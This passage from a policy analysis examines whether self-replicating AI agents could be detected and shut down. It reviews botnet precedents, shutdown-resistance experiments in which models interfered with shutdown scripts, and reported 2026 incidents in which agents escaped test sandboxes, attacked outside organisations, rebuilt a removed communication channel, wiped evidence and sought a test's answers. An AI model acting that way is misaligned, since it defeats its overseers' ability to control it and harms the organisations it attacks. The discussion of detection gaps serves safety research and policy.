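Governments have never had to remove a population of AI agents, but they have tried for decades, with mixed results, to shut down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely.

In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the most damaging botnets of its time, and used them to send infected computers an update that removed the program. Criminals had rebuilt it by November. In 2014, the FBI and its partners broke up GameOver Zeus, a botnet that should have been harder to stop because it had no central server and infected computers passed instructions to one another. They did this by getting the infected machines to report to computers that investigators controlled.

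The Conficker worm is the more worrying precedent. Defenders cut its operators off from the computers it had infected in 2009, and the operators abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. Conficker survived without maintenance or any ability to adapt because many owners never cleaned their computers.

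In most takedowns, investigators separated the hijacked computers from the people who ran them. Full replicas have no such people, and every copy can make its own decisions, so defenders would have to clean machines one by one, which is slower. A population that contains only a few models is much easier to stop. The Toronto worm's copies on weak machines, for example, would have had no model to direct them once someone removed the ones they relied on.

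Conficker also had the advantage that the owners of infected computers barely noticed it. They would be more likely to notice a language model, because it ties up a GPU that they may want to use.

Moving the weights also creates traffic. If 1,000 copies make 200 new ones a day, each with a 54 GB file, they move nearly 11 terabytes a day. A conventional worm with a one-megabyte program would move 200 megabytes. But the copies' traffic would be spread over 200 networks, and each network's owner would see only one large download. O'Reilly's point that a transfer of this size stands out therefore applies best to defenders who can see many networks at once, such as cloud companies and internet providers. If the copies download their weights from a public site, the site's operator is in an even better position, since it can count the requests and take the file down.

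### How governments and companies would respond

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Participants played senior US national security officials who had to advise the president about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

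Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted a plan for identifying infected systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and said the United States had neither worked out how to do this nor built the means. Before they knew the cause, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. Delay would help a replicating population, which could double with each week spent finding the culprit.

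The exercise is poor evidence that replicating agents would win, because the scenario assumed they already controlled robots, drones and parts of the water and power supply. It is better evidence about how prepared the government is. Smith and colleagues report that the government would have limited means of seeing what the agents were doing and would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

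*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes measures that become harsher with the severity of the incident. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next level is shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the harshest is shutting down power supplies and factories. The paper also distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If a government lifted its emergency measures after containment alone, dormant copies could start up again. In the growth example above, one survivor out of a thousand would restore the population in ten weeks.

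The harshest measures would themselves be disastrous. Gruetzemacher notes that losing power could directly affect people on life support and that losing digital infrastructure could wreck supply chains. He cites work by Michael Vermeer of RAND on global options such as shutting down the internet. A government would presumably consider such measures only if the agents were already causing, or about to cause, comparable harm. Copies that did little visible harm would face ordinary police work and company security teams, so a replicator of modest skill would have a better chance of surviving.

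Governments have started to plan for emergencies of this kind. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen security around model weights. This could keep a closed model from getting out, but it would not protect against copies of an open-weight model.

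Kill switches have the same limitation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use, because a strong AI system runs on many computers and can't be stopped by unplugging one. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls mandatory kill switches and most other controls futile, because anyone can download an open model nearly as good as the best closed ones. That is a strong argument against relying on a switch inside the model or its developer's service, but a weaker one against takedowns, because the owner of a computer can delete a copy without help from the company that trained it.

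Shutting down copies requires finding them first. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about how outsiders might do this. The most promising infrastructure signal they identify is traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that relies on such a service has to contact it at every reasoning step. Spotting replication directly is harder. They rate it as highly valuable, but its feasibility as low with public information and high with a regulator's access to private data.

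Cloud companies hold much of the information needed for detection, but Bollinger and colleagues point out that these companies are not the ones currently watching for AI safety risks. An agreement to share data could improve detection without new technology. It would help least with an open-weight agent that runs its own model on someone's private machine, since such an agent has no outside service to contact. The evidence from the replication experiments is also strongest for this kind of agent.

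### Whether models resist being switched off

A population of copies can outlast attempts to shut it down only if the copies keep trying to stay running, either because somebody told them to or because they are inclined to. The best-known tests of that inclination come from Palisade. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown, or interfere with the shutdown program and finish its work.

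In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, interfered with shutdown at least sometimes. In some conditions, a model did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates depended heavily on that instruction's wording and position. In an earlier round of 100 trials per condition, OpenAI's o3 interfered 79 times without an instruction to allow shutdown and 7 times with one.

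Critics thought the set-up was contrived because it gave the model two conflicting instructions: to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind reran the experiment with a prompt that made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that o3 had resisted because it was trying too hard to finish its task, which would explain its behavior without assuming that it valued its own survival.

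Palisade still found some resistance in later experiments with fairly clear instructions, so ambiguity may not explain all of it. An agent that removes an obstacle to finishing its work can be hard to stop whatever its reasons. But interfering with one program on one machine is far easier than hiding from investigators for months, and none of these models tried to start a copy elsewhere. The tests are evidence that some models will occasionally work around a shutdown when it gets in the way of a task, but they provide little evidence about whether models would try to replicate in order to survive.

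### What happened in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests but reached real organisations. Sourbut's categories help to sort them. An AI breaks out when it gets past the limits of its assigned environment, and breaks in when it enters someone else's systems. In a full escape, it would keep running where its developer could no longer switch it off.

In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Dillingham writes in *Control Failure* that the models were not trying to escape and had inferred that the answers to their test were probably on Hugging Face's servers. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.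 On either account, the agents broke out to get a better result rather than to survive.

The agents did not fully escape. Hyperdimensional points out that they never moved their weights off OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort someone could have found the machines and shut them off. But someone would first have had to notice that something was wrong, which took OpenAI eight days.

One episode from this case is the closest thing in 2026 to a population of agents recovering from an attempt to remove it. According to CovertSwarm, a security company, OpenAI discovered the agents' message channel after they overloaded the service that hosted it. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service. Within days, the agents had a new channel. They adapted to a defender who changed the conditions they were working under, which the agents in the replication experiments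 never had to do. But OpenAI had closed the channel without shutting down the agents, and it was still starting them and supplying their computers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The package spread, but there is no suggestion that it contained the model, so those systems were not running replicas.

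The AI Security Institute reported a third set of cases. Fortune (2026) describes agents built on Mythos that created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. An OpenAI model also took actions that nobody had approved. The institute called some of this "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". A copy that can wipe evidence well will last longer, though these agents evidently didn't do it well enough to escape the institute's notice.

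The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in the three incidents it examined. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) counts the summer's cases as AI incidents even when defenders contained the attack before it did damage.

Others object to calling the agents rogue. An expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argues that people had rewarded the models for reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual security and underestimated what would happen. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but doesn't take it to mean that the model had developed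 malicious goals. His seems the fairer reading, and it doesn't weaken the evidence of what the models can do. The Loughborough expert also says security professionals should take seriously the models' ability to combine several weaknesses in a long sequence of actions.

No case made public by late 2026 involved copies that sustained themselves outside a developer's control. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss of control of the kind they were trying to detect. In October, after the summer's incidents, Sourbut still treated full escape as hypothetical.

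How reassuring this is depends on how many copies there are. A handful of quiet copies on neglected machines might well go unreported, because replication is hard for outsiders to detect. A fast-growing population could not stay hidden for long. If it doubled every week, a single copy would become more than 16 million in 24 weeks, and the owners of that many machines would have noticed.

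## Would a replicator of modest skill be dangerous enough to serve as a threshold?

A few copies that stay quiet enough to go unnoticed may do very little harm, which makes it harder to use ARA as a danger threshold. If replication takes only modest skills, AI systems will manage it early, but a system with only those skills can't do much else. If it takes something close to general intelligence, any system that can do it is alarming, but that system will probably have passed other tests of dangerous ability already, so a developer that waited for this one would be acting late.

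### What many weak copies could do

People who think a weak replicator is dangerous mostly point to how many copies of it there could be. Kinniment and colleagues expected large populations to turn "low-tech" crimes such as blackmail into a serious threat, and METR's later estimate of what agents could earn from fraud relies on the same idea.

How serious this is depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic (2023) set a standard in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of commitments about safeguards for its models: thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. Suppose 100,000 copies each do $1,000 of damage a day through fraud and extortion. Together they do

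100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million a day.

That would be an enormous crime wave, but reaching $200 billion would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The copies would need 100,000 suitable GPUs throughout. They would also compete with one another for victims, and banks would become more careful as losses grew.

A short burst of destruction can do more harm. NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage, so about 20 attacks of that size would reach $200 billion. But NotPetya contained no AI, so a program can be very destructive without being intelligent, and we can't infer much from this example about how much worse a language model would make such an attack. A model would add the ability to find ways into machines that a fixed list of attacks would miss.

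### Who would release one

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade argues that criminals and government-aligned groups might release a self-replicating agent to collect intelligence, evade sanctions or keep their access to a network after its owner has tried to remove them. Renting the GPU for one of the smaller models in its experiments costs $1 to $2 an hour, which would deter very few people.

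Replication is of limited use to a criminal who wants money, though, because someone who rents 100 GPUs can run 100 agents without any of them copying itself. Replication adds free hardware and a chance that the operation will survive its owner's arrest, but the criminal gives up some control over the agents and has to find a way to collect what they earn. The criminal could also sell time on a stolen GPU. If that time sells for $48 a day, running a copy on the GPU makes sense only if the copy earns more.

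Governments that want lasting access to an enemy's networks, and people who want a spectacle, have a better reason to release a replicator than people who mainly want money. Deliberate release is probably the most plausible way for a weak replicator to cause harm, because it takes only one willing person.

Self-replicating software may appear even if nobody decides to start an outbreak. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model worked on the same software with competing objectives and ended up deploying self-replicating malware against one another. This is different from the agents making replicas of themselves.

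### Copies that nobody can recall

Palisade also stresses that a spreading population can't be shut down from any single point. How much this matters depends on what the copies do. Conficker was still on nearly a million machines six years after its operators abandoned it, but by then it was mostly a nuisance.

Copies that are harmless at first might become dangerous later. In 2023, Anthropic saw a small risk that a stolen model could survive and spread after someone found better ways to train or equip it, because such improvements are hard to predict. A replicator might also improve without any training. An agent that can install its own weights on a new machine can probably install a newer open-weight model instead. In Palisade's tests, agents built on closed models installed open-weight models in this way. A population that could barely survive one year could therefore be running much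 better models the next.

This is a good argument, but it has limits. The newer model has to fit on the machines that the copies already hold, and it may refuse to continue, as one of Palisade's models did in most of its later runs. Anyone could also release a fresh agent built on the same newer model, so the old population would mainly contribute a head start. If the old population held 10,000 machines and a fresh one doubled every week, the head start would be about 13 weeks, the time a single copy needs to become 10,000. That could matter a great deal in an emergency, but it wouldn't determine whether the world was safe.

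### The case that it is costly malware

The sceptics doubt that copies would get far or do much. O'Reilly, quoted by Futurism, expects ordinary monitoring to make the copies much less frightening. The forum sceptic who replied to Segerie accepted that models might manage the tasks, but thought hiding at the edges of society would keep them weak.

A language model's size and need for a GPU also make it hard for attackers to put inside malware. A weak replicator might even help defenders prepare for better ones. That hope is a little optimistic, since defenders don't always act on a warning even when it comes with a solution, as WannaCry showed.

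The most persuasive sceptical argument is that causing a catastrophe requires abilities that ARA does not imply. An agent can rent a server and install software without knowing how to make a biological weapon. If it does know how, it is dangerous whether or not it can copy itself, and a developer can test for that knowledge directly.

ARA still makes a difference in that case, because a company can block dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts only when the model runs on its own servers. Kinniment and colleagues describe replication as something that could amplify a system's other abilities, whether people use the system to do harm or it pursues harmful aims itself. Replication would therefore add little danger if the agent had few harmful abilities.

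A replicator of modest skill looks capable of costly crime but unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Uuk and colleagues think weak evidence for a risk like this is a reason for regulators to fund better tests, because a loss of control could be irreversible, but they warn against taking resources from risks supported by stronger evidence. On this view, tests of replication are fairly good value because they also help assess the risk of deliberate misuse.

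### From a trigger to a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of "autonomous replication in the lab".

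Anthropic planned to test for those signs with a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This test was very cautious, because a model that succeeded in only 6.7% of its attempts would have an even chance of passing each task and, with the five tasks that Anthropic listed as examples, an even chance of reaching the threshold. Anthropic chose these numbers because it thought a 10% success rate would be easy to improve.

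Anthropic committed that if a model reached the threshold, the company would protect the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them, and would pause training if those protections weren't ready.

Yet Anthropic thought such a model would be "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" and would fail to get past even simple security around its weights. Anthropic was mainly concerned that someone would steal the weights. It reserved real-world replication for a provisional ASL-4, which would cover a model that could gain resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, but that a focused human effort could still stop. It suggested that systems able to survive concerted human resistance might belong at a higher level.

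That was a sensible way to handle an ability that might arrive early but do only modest harm, because the safeguards would grow with the ability. But version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) soon dropped this approach and made the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require ASL-3.

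Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3 safeguards. In a forum discussion of the change, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic found it unsettling that the company had downgraded the threshold without explaining its reasoning. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic said that its opinion had changed but not what it had learned about replication in the intervening year. Anthropic's wording also leaves open whether a more capable replicator would need ASL-3 safeguards.

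People had trouble agreeing on what the old threshold was, and it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that outsiders can't identify. A later Anthropic test report used the same pass mark on five tasks as a "yellow line", a warning set below the real limit. In another discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy but might have used a bad test for the warning.

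### Automated research takes its place

The 2024 policy added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or if it sped up AI progress so much that roughly two years' worth happened in one. Anthropic worried that such a model could produce advances faster than anyone could assess them. It meant the checkpoint to come before both automated research and full replication, so that a single set of software tasks would give warning of either.

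Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, then dropped replication from the thresholds altogether. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems well placed to commit sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy was a collective action problem: if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That explains why the company stopped making some promises unconditionally, but not why it dropped replication.

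| Date | Policy | Role of replication | What a model's passing would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Trigger | ASL-3 safeguards, and a pause if they weren't ready |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | One of the dangers beyond a checkpoint | More tests and faster preparation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Research category | No automatic effect on a release |
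| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold of its own | Nothing specific to replication |

The change removed less protection than it appears to from the table. Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections, which include security for the model weights, because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A replication trigger would have required much the same security. The sabotage threshold also covers some cases of replication, since a model that copied itself inside the company would be evading its developer's control.

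However, the new threshold is harder to measure. An evaluator can check whether a copy answers requests on another machine, but whether a model could replace a researcher is a matter of opinion until somebody tries it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its existing threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

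The threshold is also harder to reach now. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with milder safeguards. A replication test could serve as one of these.

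OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the company moved replication from a tracked category to a research category in its Preparedness Framework, so the ability no longer decides whether OpenAI can release a model. Research categories cover abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, which include having a plausible and measurable route to that harm. OpenAI kept tracking AI self-improvement, so both companies came to treat automated research as the more serious danger.

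Neither company seems to have restored the replication threshold after the incidents of summer 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so it can't be a response to the attack. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. The incidents also support restoring the threshold less than they might appear to, because the agents did their damage by breaking into other people's systems, without moving their weights. A test of hacking ability, or of how agents behave when nobody stops them, would have been more relevant.

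### Red lines in official texts

International statements have been firmer. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, endorsed by Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and thousands of others, call for strict controls on AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing went further, agreeing that an AI should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, only when people have explicitly approved this and help it to do so. The governments at that year's AI summit in Seoul named replication without human permission as a way models might evade oversight, but did not ban it.

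The introductory text of the EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks, and Uuk and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, companies' own policies served as a foundation for the EU act and for laws in California and New York. If later laws copy the companies' current thresholds, they may leave replication out too.

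### A limit on ability or on conduct

The Beijing red line has already failed as a limit on what AI systems can do. By March 2025, 11 of the 32 models in Fudan's second experiment could copy themselves to another container, and several of those were open-weight models that anyone could download. The agents did have human help, since researchers gave them the machines and the instructions. But if replication with such help doesn't count as crossing the line, the limit covers only a very capable and independent replicator, and a small model could spread a long way without crossing it.

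Nobody can enforce a limit on an ability that models on thousands of private computers already have, but governments could still limit what people do with it. They could forbid people to release self-replicating agents of any size on networks they don't own, and require companies to get approval before letting an agent copy itself. Many countries already punish people who spread malware, so these rules would mostly extend existing law. They would deter companies and careful researchers more than criminals, and would have no effect on an agent that nobody had deliberately released.

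Developers could instead raise the threshold to the ability to survive determined opposition, which Anthropic placed beyond ASL-4 in 2023. No system is known to have that ability. But testing for it safely would be extremely difficult, and a developer might learn that a model had reached the threshold only after trying and failing to remove the model.

### What a pass would warn of

A replication threshold is useful as a warning only if something worse tends to follow and there is time to act. Passing a replication test would be a reasonable sign that automated research was approaching if only broadly capable models could do it. It would be much weaker evidence if a small model could pass with a well-designed harness, because the harness may have supplied the skill the model lacked. Even large models with almost identical general scores got very different results in Palisade's test.

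Replication tests give better warning of stronger replicators, but the warning can be short. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, made a working copy in 16% of Palisade's runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, did so in 81%. A developer with a trigger at 50% would have passed it in a single release, so the trigger would need to be much lower to leave time to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests how long everyone else would then have to prepare.

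A single pass-or-fail test also stops being informative once small models can pass it. Evaluators could keep it useful as a warning by adding harder stages. The first stage would test replication on an undefended machine, the second would add ordinary monitoring on the target network, and the third would add people trying to remove the copies. Defenders would then learn something new from a rise in success at the second stage.

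### When switching it off stops being a plan

Replication is most defensible as a threshold for when a developer's safety argument needs more support. Developers often argue that a model is safe because they can watch it, restrict it or switch it off. Once a model can run copies of itself elsewhere, that argument needs other support, such as evidence that nobody can steal the weights or that the model's other abilities are too weak to matter. This applies even to a replicator of modest skill, because the developer can lose control of the copies however capable they are.

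A model's passing the test should therefore change what its developer has to prove, but not automatically stop a release. If a closed model passed, the developer would have reason to check the security around the weights and look for unexpected copies on its own clusters. Evaluators would also have to judge the model's other abilities as if many copies might be running for a long time without safeguards.

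The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it after release or stop people from training away its refusals. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might be hard or impossible for a dangerous model to pass the required misuse tests if its weights were public. So for these models a threshold is useful only before release, when the developer can still delay, publish a weaker model or keep the weights private.

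Even then, holding back one model achieves little if equally capable ones are already available. Only cloud companies, GPU owners and the teams that would have to find the copies can still act on a test result. Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring after release necessary but insufficient, because the worst incidents may be impossible to detect or reverse. Developers cannot recall small open-weight models, so a successful replication test of one is mainly a reason for these groups to prepare.
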